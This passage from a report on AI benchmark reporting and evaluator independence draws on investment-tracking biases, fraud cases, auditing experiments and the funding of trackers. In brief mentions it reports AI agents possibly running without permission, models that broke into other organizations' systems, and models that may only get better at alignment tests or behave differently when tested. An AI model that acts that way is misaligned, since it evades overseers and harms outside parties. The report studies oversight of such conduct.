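| Fidelity Monitor & Insight (stock portfolios) | Dec. 1986 | 12.4% | 11.2% | +1.2 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
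| The Blue Chip Investor | Dec. 1990 | 8.7% | 11.3% | −2.6 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Investor Advisory Service | Dec. 1995 | 12.0% | 10.3% | +1.7 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| The Buyback Letter | Dec. 1996 | 11.4% | 10.0% | +1.4 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Nate's Notes | Dec. 1999 | 13.9% | 8.3% | +5.7 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The Wagmore Advisory Letter | Aug. 2013 | 1.3% | 14.0% | −12.7 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| BuySellDoNothing.com | Sept. 2017 | 12.9% | 14.3% | −1.3 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
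| The Little River Investment Guide | June 2020 | 5.7% | 16.8% | −11.2 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Market Tidings | Sept. 2020 | 8.3% | 15.8% | −7.4 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Wayman Value Investing | Dec. 2023 | 13.8% | 22.5% | −8.7 | 0.55 | 1.53 |

Seven of the 13 newsletters have beaten the index. Adjusted for risk, six are ahead, six are behind, and Nate's Notes is level. Nate's Notes has gained 5.7 percentage points a year more than the index, but its returns have been so much more volatile that subscribers earned no more per unit of risk.

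Seven out of 13 is a surprisingly good result. When the digest closed, fewer than 10% of the advisers with complete records since 1980 had beaten the market. The current group probably looks better because old newsletters with poor records have closed or decided not to pay for tracking. In the table, seven of the eight newsletters that Hulbert has tracked since 1999 or earlier are ahead of the index, and all five he has added since 2013 are behind. The index has risen unusually fast since 2013, which makes it harder to beat, but that would not explain why so many of the older newsletters are ahead.

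The list also includes a newsletter that stopped publishing in 2021. Hulbert Ratings follows trades that the newsletter's editor sends by email, so it has no ordinary subscriber's experience to copy.

### What researchers found in Hulbert's data

Hulbert's old data is more useful for research than the current list because he kept the results of newsletters that closed. Each record started on the day the first issue arrived. Graham and Harvey's 1996 journal article covered 237 newsletter strategies from June 1980 to December 1992, and only 13 of them lasted the whole period.

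These strategies told subscribers how to divide their money between stocks and cash. To judge them fairly, Graham and Harvey compared each one with a fixed mix of stocks and cash that was equally volatile. For a newsletter half as volatile as the stock market, the mix was about half stocks and half cash. Of the 237 strategies, 200 (84%) did worse than their matching mixes. An equal investment in all of them would have earned 10.9% a year after trading costs, about 1.5 points less than the matching mix.

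Failure was also more persistent than success. On a risk-adjusted basis, a strategy that beat the market one year had a 37% chance of beating it again the next, while one that trailed the market had a 68% chance of trailing it again.

In *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (1997), Graham and Harvey examined 326 strategies from 1983 to 1995 and again found that newsletters as a group had no special knowledge of where the market was going. They left open the possibility that newsletters on a run of correct calls were worth following.

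Newsletters that picked individual stocks did little better. Jaffe and Mahoney (1998) found that the newsletters' picks did not outperform comparable stocks. According to a summary by LeCompte, in *Classic Paper*, the recommended portfolios gained 1.32% a month before trading costs between 1980 and 1996, while the S&P 500 gained 1.26%. That is a difference of about 0.7 percentage points a year. At the commission Hulbert charged in 1998, replacing half the portfolio each year would have cost slightly more than that, and newsletters typically recommended much more trading than mutual funds carried out.

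Metrick (1998), in *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, studied every stock recommendation from 153 newsletters over 17 years. Some newsletters had excellent records, but no more than chance would produce. Even if none of the 153 had any skill, about four would land in the top 2.5% of results expected from luck alone. Metrick also found that buying the picks of recent winners did not bring unusual profits.

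A subscriber who read only the advertisements would have seen mostly the lucky newsletters. All of these studies depended on a record that also included the rest, which Hulbert had kept for years before anyone used it in such a study.

### Four biases in investment records

*Survivorship bias* arises when failures drop out of a record. It raises the average, and the effect can grow with time. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) found that leaving out dead American funds raised the average return by 0.07% a year in one-year samples and by 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Over 15 years, $10,000 grows to about $31,700 at 8% a year, compared with $27,600 at 7%.

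Brown and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that survivorship can also make luck look like skill. Suppose all funds are equally skilled but some take bigger risks, and the worst performers close each year. A risky fund that stays open has probably had some very good years, since its returns swing widely and it has avoided the worst results. It therefore tends to look good one year and again the next.

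Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, repeated the simulation behind this argument. They created 600 equally skilled funds and removed the worst 10% each year, leaving 393 after four years. Among the survivors, the better half in one year also tended to do better in the next, although skill played no part. But when they divided the survivors into eight groups, the worst group later did better than the groups just above it. Real mutual funds did not show this pattern, so some of their persistence was probably genuine. A history of AI progress that included only models still on sale would similarly leave out the disappointing ones that developers withdrew early.

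*Backfill bias* is common in databases of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions. Hedge funds report their results voluntarily, as Liang notes in *Hedge Funds The Living and the Dead*. A fund can wait until it has had a good year or two, then join a database and add its earlier returns. Funds that start badly may never join. William Fung and David Hsieh estimated in 2000 that this raised the average reported return by about 1.4 percentage points a year, based on how far the average fell when they left out each fund's first 12 months. An AI developer would create the same bias by starting to report a benchmark only once its models did well on it, then adding scores for the models that led up to that success.

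*Incubation bias* comes from starting several funds in private and selling only those that succeed. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk. When they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other new funds, but their outperformance then disappeared. The Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that started about a dozen private funds, one of which returned 30%. After the firm publicized that fund, investors put over $2 billion into it, and the fund's later performance was mediocre.

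Luck could produce most of such a lead. If chance moves each fund's annual return by about 8 points, the best of 12 equally good funds will beat their average by about 13 points in a typical year. However, not every firm incubates funds to pick the winners. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many released funds had done badly in incubation. Firms seem to have launched them partly because they were in popular categories that would attract money anyway. Meta's private testing of 27 variants on LMArena was a form of incubation, and developers may similarly release a variant for reasons other than its score.

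*Revision bias* arises when someone changes old results after investors have seen them. In a 2015 paper, Andrew Patton, Tarun Ramadorai and Michael Streatfield compared successive copies of hedge-fund databases from 2007 to 2011. Nearly 40% of the funds had changed at least one past return. Downward changes were more common than upward ones, so investors had first seen figures that were too good on average. Funds that revised their histories later performed worse than funds that had not. OpenAI's edits to the Astra launch post are the closest parallel in AI. One set of edits is weak evidence about a developer, but trackers with years of saved copies could test whether frequent revision predicts larger reporting gaps.

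### Standards for reporting performance

The investment industry has developed rules against several of these biases. The Global Investment Performance Standards come from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. A firm that follows them must place every fee-paying account it manages at its own discretion in at least one composite, the combined record of accounts with the same strategy. Suppose a firm runs ten equally large accounts with one strategy, and one gains 20% while the others gain 6%. The composite gains 7.4%, so the firm can't advertise the 20% as typical. If a client leaves, the account's past returns stay in the composite.

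An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, for example by listing every coding benchmark it runs and publishing all the scores at each launch. It would still have some control over what it reports, just as investment firms define their own composites and could draw one narrowly around a successful strategy. The investment standards are also voluntary, and firms can claim to follow them without hiring an outside verifier.

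S&P Dow Jones Indices, which produces stock indexes, publishes the SPIVA scorecards. These compare actively managed funds, whose managers choose investments, with an index of the same type of investment. To account for survivorship, the scorecards count all the funds that existed at the beginning of a period. Suppose there were 100 funds, 60 survived, and 24 of those beat the index. Counting only survivors would give a success rate of 40%, but SPIVA would report 24%.

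About 65% of funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2024, and about 90% did worse over the 15 years to 2024. S&P earns fees from funds that copy its indexes, so it benefits from these results. But anyone with the fund data can repeat the calculation, which limits how much S&P could skew the results.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its current marketing rule for investment advisers in 2020, and firms had to comply from November 2022. Advisers who advertise returns before fees must show returns after fees just as prominently. For most products, advisers must also give results for the past one, five and ten years, so they can't choose only the best period. They must have a reasonable basis for believing they can support their factual claims if the SEC asks. The rule also restricts hypothetical results, such as those from a backtest,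 which estimates how a trading strategy would have performed by applying it to past prices.

### F-Squared's track record

F-Squared Investments, a small company in Boston, shows why regulators worry about backtests. In September 2008 it announced a strategy called AlphaSector, which it said it had used to manage clients' money since 2001. AlphaSector had supposedly beaten the S&P 500 by three percentage points a year. By early 2010 F-Squared was advertising a total gain of 198% since 2001, compared with 13.5% for the index. Gandel (2014) reported in *The fund that was too good to be true* that the company's business grew to more than $28 billion.

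No client had earned those early returns; F-Squared later said it had not started managing clients' money until February 2009. Its first press release described the returns as hypothetical, but other materials said the index was "not backtested". The SEC also found that the calculation applied trading signals a week before they could have existed, an error that resembles the contamination of an AI benchmark and greatly increased the apparent gains.

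F-Squared removed the results for 2001 to 2008 from its website in October 2013, after telling clients about an SEC investigation. In December 2014 it admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million. Misleading advertisements by investment advisers were already illegal before the 2020 marketing rule. The SEC could demand records and impose a penalty, which Hulbert never could, but F-Squared still advertised falsely for five years.

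### Where the analogy breaks down

Investment returns share one unit. A 10% gain means the same whether it comes from bank shares or gold mines, and the investor can spend it. AI scores have no common unit, so a model that gains 5 points on a mathematics test and loses 5 on a coding test has not necessarily stayed the same. Artificial Analysis had to choose weights for its index before it could rank models. Investors do disagree about how to allow for risk, and The Prudent Speculator is ahead of the stock index by one measure and behind it by another, but they are choosing between a few well-understood formulas.

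Hulbert also measured newsletters' results using stock prices, which thousands of buyers and sellers set and no tracker or newsletter could change. He had to decide which trades to count and what they cost, but his results could be wrong only in fairly limited ways. For an AI benchmark, someone has to write the questions, decide which answers are right, and build the harness. Two honest testers can get scores that differ by 10 points or more because they use different software.

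Hulbert Ratings can compare a newsletter with the Wilshire 5000 from 1980 to 2026 because an index has no maximum score and nobody can memorize next year's prices. AI benchmarks become too easy or leak into training data, so a tracker has to keep replacing them. AI models also change faster than newsletters. Investment Quality Trends has had a model portfolio on record since 1985, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within three months.

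AI trackers can collect results faster than investment monitors, which makes their job easier in one respect. A tracker can give a model 500 tasks in a day and repeat them the next morning, while the market produces only one result per year, and much of it is luck. Suppose an adviser's true average advantage over the index is 2 points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. After T years, the standard error of the average difference is 10/√T points, so it would take about 96 years for 2 points to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. This is why Hulbert, writing in 2016, advised investors to look at about 15 years of returns and give little weight to recent ones, although even 15 years would not be enough to identify this adviser.

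An unchanged AI model that solves 80% of a set of tasks today will probably solve about 80% of similar tasks tomorrow, whereas an investment newsletter's success in one year does little to predict its success in the next. Hulbert's data therefore don't show that AI developers' scores are mostly luck. The newsletter studies support keeping failures in the record and measuring what an ordinary customer gets, but they aren't evidence about how good AI models are.

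### Whether tracking changed behavior

Hulbert's tracking seems to have made newsletters clearer. In his first annual review, in the mid-1980s, fewer than half of 45 newsletters gave advice that an investor could follow step by step. By 1998 many more had created model portfolios, and Hulbert thought this was at least partly because he was tracking them. Publishers also benefited, because a model portfolio gave them more control over how Hulbert measured their newsletters. AI developers have a similar reason to publish their benchmark settings.

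Advertising improved much less. Hulbert said he had naively expected that tracking would curb outrageous claims, but after 18 years he saw little progress. Some publishers used his rankings to mislead people. One newsletter, Mutual Fund Investing, claimed that Hulbert rated it first, but smaller text limited the claim to the 25 best-known newsletters. Hulbert suspected that the publisher had left out every competitor that had done better.

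In a similar later case, Mark Grimaldi, who ran a newsletter with the personal-finance author Suze Orman, claimed a No. 1 ranking from Hulbert and supported it with a spreadsheet of the digest's data. Hulbert replied that he had never awarded the ranking and did not use that method. The spreadsheet also omitted three newsletters with higher scores, so Grimaldi's two newsletters were fourth and fifth even by his own method, as Zweig reported in *'We're No. 1,' Says Suze Orman's Newsletter Guru. Is He Right?*. A tracker's reputation can be useful in advertising, but trackers that publish complete, dated rankings at least make such claims easy to check.

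In 2016 Hulbert wrote that outright lies about performance were fairly rare and that misleading presentation was far more common. The AI evidence suggests something similar. Tracking may have deterred lies, or misleading presentation may always have been easier. Hulbert's data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody tracked newsletters before 1980 and there was no comparable group that he didn't track.

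Tracking had more effect when a regulator could act on the same facts. The newsletter editor Stephen Leeb advertised that his signals could have turned $10,000 into about $43 million in 12 years, which requires doubling every year. Hulbert pointed out in a Forbes column that Leeb had calculated this in hindsight. About two years later, the SEC accused Leeb of using false pretenses to attract people to his mutual fund, and he paid a fine without admitting guilt. The SEC could act because Leeb ran a fund as well as a newsletter, and it may have found the problem without Hulbert's help.

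Evidence on how investors respond to performance records is mixed. Jaffe and Mahoney found that newsletters with poor results were more likely to close, so subscribers probably responded to performance, though they could have learned about it from their own losses. Investors can also respond to misleading records, as they did when they put extra money into incubated funds. F-Squared's funds attracted another $7 billion in the year after it disclosed the SEC investigation and removed its early results. Many of those investors bought through financial advisers and may never have seen the correction.

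Over time, many investors have stopped looking for the best adviser. Index funds now hold more money in the United States than actively managed funds. Hulbert and SPIVA may have contributed by showing how few advisers beat the market, but index funds also charge less, and academic researchers had recommended them for decades. AI customers can't buy the average of all models, so they still have to choose between products and need to know which claims about them are true.

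## Who pays for tracking and what independence requires

AI customers can't check every claim themselves, so someone has to pay a tracker to do it, and whoever pays may want a say in the results. Hulbert funded his digest with readers' subscriptions and funds his current company with flat fees from newsletters. AI trackers draw on a wider mix of donations, taxes, subscriptions, developers' fees and venture capital.

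### Four parts of independence

A developer can influence a tracker by funding it, deciding which models it may see, choosing the tests, or approving the report before publication. People often call a tracker independent if it takes no money from the companies it tests, but those companies can still influence it in the other three ways.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would accept donations from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

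METR still needs developers for access. In early 2026 it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains the terms. No company could veto the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But each company could remove non-public information about itself, and could leave the project unannounced at any time before it approved the use of that information. METR first wrote a private report for each company, so a company could have read an unfavorable report and left without readers knowing.

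METR also acknowledges that wanting to protect its working relationships influenced it in subtler ways. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided obvious comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

Apollo Research generally charges developers a market rate for testing their models, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The fee can't depend on the result, Apollo takes no other grants or investments from these companies, and employees with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it. These rules protect the result of any one contract, but they do less to address the risk that a developer will hire a more lenient tester next time.

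Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can test released models without anyone's permission. They choose the tests and publish what they find, but they have access only to what customers can buy. AISI is publicly funded and has deep access, but the White House interrupted that access in September 2026.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this publicly without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and its record score in December. Epoch then disclosed the funding but did not explain what access OpenAI had to the benchmark.

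The full terms of OpenAI's agreement with Epoch AI came out after complaints. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

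Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know any of this. Most of them had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a post summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The contract didn't excuse Epoch's failure to inform them, since it allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

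In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept the agreement. Even without training on the problems themselves, a developer could use them to decide which kinds of mathematics to train its models on.

The 50 held-back problems are a partial check. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the other 50, something is wrong. But the sets are small. For a model that solves 80% of the problems in both, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so the gap must exceed 12 points to be convincing.

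Epoch scored the released o3 far below what OpenAI had announced, so OpenAI's money does not seem to have bought it a favorable score. But Epoch had given up the right to say who was paying. Rival developers were also at a disadvantage, because only OpenAI could study the problems.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It has kept at least the promise of public disclosure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The same page reports that in June 2026 Epoch made a major correction, fixing 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350. OpenAI paid Epoch for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" that year. If that audit led to the correction, OpenAI also paid to find errors that affected every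 company's scores.

### The trackers' finances

| Tracker | Main income | What developers provide | Protection against conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Grants | Fees for some projects | Seeks full editorial control; discloses sponsors and data access |
| METR | Donations | Free use of models | Takes no money from developers or their employees |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private benchmarking | Fees for private benchmarking | Developers can't pay for a place in the public rankings |
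| Arena | Paid evaluations, venture capital | Fees | Public testing rules |
| ARC Prize | Donations | Not clear | Public testing policy |
| AVERI | Donations | Offers of free model use; gifts from some employees | No donor supplies a majority |

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists about $50 million in donations since 2022, counting only those with a stated amount. About 96% of that total came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of the foundation's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this has affected Epoch's results, but a tracker that depends on a single donor would struggle if that donor withdrew.

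Epoch has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It doesn't publish the amounts, so readers can't tell how much it would lose if one of them stopped hiring it. Epoch also keeps part of its savings in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that this will give it more money when its work matters most. That makes sense as insurance, but it means Epoch gains financially when the industry it measures does well.

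Artificial Analysis is a private company and publishes much less about its finances. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, told the Latent Space podcast in early 2026 that it sells subscriptions to businesses and private benchmarking to AI companies. They said it also tests models through accounts that don't reveal its identity, much as Hulbert subscribed to newsletters anonymously.

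Arena has grown fastest. Annualized revenue from its paid evaluations rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026). Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI, so each has a stake in a company that Arena ranks. On the day it announced the funding, Arena also launched an index of how well models are aligned with human values.

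ARC Prize is a nonprofit, but its founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, started an AI company, Ndea, in 2025. Their commitment to certain research approaches could make them more skeptical of others, though ARC Prize's puzzles have objective answers, which limits how much this could affect scores.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), co-founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI developers. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives of those companies. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking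 Machines Lab have also offered free use of their models. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI products and would benefit if audits became common. Apart from some pilot projects, AVERI doesn't plan to conduct audits itself, so it has less to gain from winning developers' business.

### Six ways to pay

| Source of money | Example | Whom the tracker has to please |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | METR, Epoch AI | Donors |
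| Government | AISI, NIST | Ministers and legislators |
| Users' subscriptions | Artificial Analysis, in part | Companies that buy AI |
| Developers' fees | Apollo Research | The companies it tests |
| Venture capital | Arena | Investors who expect growth |
| Pooled fund | None yet for AI benchmarks | The fund's managers |

Philanthropy is an attractive way to fund public rankings because donors have no obvious reason to favor one model over another. However, many donors in this field give because they worry about AI, so a tracker that repeatedly found little to worry about might struggle to raise money.

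Governments can pay for tests that no customer wants. NIST, for example, has tested companies' face recognition software for many years. Truong and colleagues report that it runs every company's software under the same conditions and keeps the test images secret, often even after the test ends. Companies give NIST their software, so the images never leave NIST, whereas a test run through a developer's API sends the questions to the developer. NIST has also started a program to evaluate AI models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

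Subscriptions give a tracker customers who want accurate results, but most readers never pay because published rankings are free. Artificial Analysis addresses this by selling more detailed data than it publishes, so ordinary users see only the headline scores and large companies get the details.

Developers can pay far more for tracking than readers can, and they already have the models. But Truong and colleagues warn that a single private body that builds a test, runs it and sells consulting may shape the test to suit its clients, even unintentionally. Venture capital doesn't remove this pressure. Investors priced Arena at 31 times its yearly revenue in October, so it has to keep growing, and its largest potential customers include the developers it ranks.

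A pooled fund would let developers pay for testing without choosing their testers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that is about $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and each assessor would switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

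Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund. The forum is the leading developers' own association, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on the rules for choosing its managers. Contributions would also be voluntary at first, so a developer that expected bad results could stay out while its rivals paid for tests that could reveal problems only in their own models.

### The cost of a small rerunning program

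Suppose a tracker reruns the best-known tests on 24 important models a year. Based on ARC Prize's runs of Astra, an expensive agent test in two harnesses costs about $45,000 per model. AVERI's budget comes to $464,000 per employee per year, including overhead. The other two prices below are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | $2,000 per model | $48,000 |
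| ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses | $45,000 per model | $1,080,000 |
| Two other agent tests, each in two harnesses | $20,000 per model | $480,000 |
| Staff | 5 people at $464,000 | $2,320,000 |
| Total | | About $3.9 million |

Leaving out ARC-AGI-3 would lower the total to about $2.8 million. Testing twice as many models with the same staff would raise it to about $5.5 million, though many models are cheaper to run than Astra. The estimate excludes the cost of writing new tests and of any work that requires access to a developer's internal systems. For comparison, METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of research could use about $5 million in 2026.

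Staff account for nearly 60% of the total. Epoch's experience suggests this share is realistic, since The Decoder reports that testers need laborious experiments to reproduce known scores before they can trust a setup. In July 2026, Epoch received a separate $600,000 grant for computing, which would cover this program's test runs for only about nine models.

Free use of models could therefore save a tracker up to 40% of its budget, but a developer could withdraw it at any time. The full price is affordable by the industry's standards, since even the smallest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie propose from a single company would fund two programs of this size.

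### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's environmental regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

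An experiment randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years. The regulator's side randomly assigned auditors to these plants, which had previously chosen their own. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee. Technicians returned to some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

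Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

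This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the audits, because chance decided which plants moved to the new one. It is weaker evidence for any single reform. The trial combined randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements, and later added the accuracy bonus, so it can't show how well a pooled fund would work without someone rechecking the results.

AI developers today can refuse a tester or end the relationship, whereas Gujarat's law required the audits and plants in the trial could not turn down their auditor. A pooled fund that let each developer reject assessors until it found a lenient one would lose much of what made the Gujarat system work. False readings in Gujarat were also often simply made up, which would be rare and risky on a public benchmark that anyone can rerun. The trial is therefore most relevant to safety tests that outsiders can't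 repeat.

### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Until around 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies that issue the bonds. They switched at different times, which gave researchers something close to an experiment.

Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of about 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Once issuers paid both agencies, the difference disappeared. S&P had raised its ratings mainly where it had most to gain, on bonds with larger expected fees or less creditworthy issuers.

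Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. Samuel Bonsall studied the same switches in 2014 and found that ratings became more informative once issuers paid, perhaps because companies shared more private information with an agency they had hired. AI testers face the same tradeoff, since a developer that pays a tester may also give it unreleased models and internal logs, and the tester may learn more from them.

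Competition from an agency with different customers seems to make credit ratings more accurate. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings of a company tracked its credit risk more closely after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began rating the same company. A small tracker funded by subscriptions or donations could similarly make it harder for testers that developers pay to be too generous, even if few people read its reports.

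### Outside bodies for launch benchmarks

A 2026 proposal would have an outside body, rather than developers, run all launch benchmarks. At least a week before release, a developer would give the body access to the model through an API and list the tests it wanted. The body would run them with a standard method and publish the results at launch. If the developer preferred its own harness, the body would run both and report both scores, as ARC Prize did with Astra. Developers could also submit their private tests, so that the body could run them on rivals' models without anyone publishing the questions.

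Nonprofits would do the testing, perhaps with a separate one for each field, such as coding or biology. Developers, governments and donors would all contribute money, but no single funder would be essential, and developers would get no board seats. Until these nonprofits exist, developers would agree on shared methods and publish a joint report.

The plan would fix much of the confusion over harnesses, attempts and settings. It would do less about selective reporting, because the developer would still choose the tests and could run them all in private first. The outside body could largely solve this by choosing a fixed core list of tests for every model. Developers could still request extra tests.

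Supporters of independent tracking point to crash testing. Euro NCAP has rated new cars since 1997, and taking part is voluntary. Car makers protested that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but five months later a Volvo did. Governments, motoring clubs and insurers back the program. When it changes its tests, it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

Cars are in some respects easier to test than AI models. Euro NCAP can crash the same car that customers buy, while a body testing an AI model before launch has to trust that the developer will release the model it submitted. The testing body could check by repeating a few tests through an ordinary account after launch. In both industries, products can also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during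 the test, and regulators took years to notice.

Financial auditing is a less encouraging precedent. Public companies must hire outside auditors, but they choose and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the US government created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors, but still let companies choose them. Brundage suggests a similar body for AI, with the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would play roughly the same role as the technicians in Gujarat who repeated the measurements.

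### Why access isn't enough

Several leading developers have promised outside evaluators more access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects that access alone is not enough. An evaluator can spend weeks inside a company and still learn little without a clear claim and an agreed way to test it.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers' safety is premature given the state of the science. Developers rarely make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at those tests, so an auditor who confirmed a score would learn little about the risk.

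The argument applies mostly to claims about losing control of AI, since checking a coding score requires no new science. Access still matters, and lack of it was the obstacle in the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026, in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that outsiders had no way to discover these incidents before the companies disclosed them, and no way to reproduce or verify them afterwards.

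Evidence also has to lead to action. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of frontier models. Of these, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of a larger group of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

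The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company that fixed a problem without crediting the tester would count as not responding, and companies have security reasons to keep some fixes quiet. Still, a tracker usually can't tell a silent fix from no fix. An access agreement could require the developer to answer each serious finding by a certain date and let the tester check the fix.

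### Why a developer would join

Developers already hire outside testers voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists reasons for doing so: confirming safety claims, adding an independent method, and bringing in expertise the company lacks. A developer can achieve all of these without letting someone else publish the scores in its launch post.

Joining has drawbacks. OpenAI replaced Astra in less than three months, so a week of outside testing is about a twelfth of a model's time as the company's best. The developer would also risk a leak before the launch and lose its choice of settings, although it could still publish its own scores alongside the official ones. Good testers may also be hard to find because, as Kahn notes, developers lure away many of the people with the right skills.

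The main argument for joining voluntarily is that the first company to join could present itself as more transparent than its rivals, whose refusals would look suspicious, especially if every model was expected to take the same core tests. But the company with the best model would gain the most from going first, and it already gets good press. A company in fourth place would have little reason to pay for an official ranking that confirmed its position.

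Pressure from large customers, insurers and investors may matter more. Brundage told Kahn that all three could demand audits, and that insurers were moving quickly. Insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if a tester is too lenient. Koivula and Tlaie caution that insurance works best for separate, local accidents. If one widely used model failed everywhere, thousands of customers could file claims at once, and insurers may refuse to cover that risk at any price.

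Governments can also require outside testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that developers of models with systemic risks should give external evaluators free access, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Procurement rules might work sooner than either, because they don't need a new regulator. If a government bought only models with outside scores on a fixed list of tests, every developer that wanted the contracts would face the same one-week delay before launch, so none would fall behind the others by agreeing to be tested.
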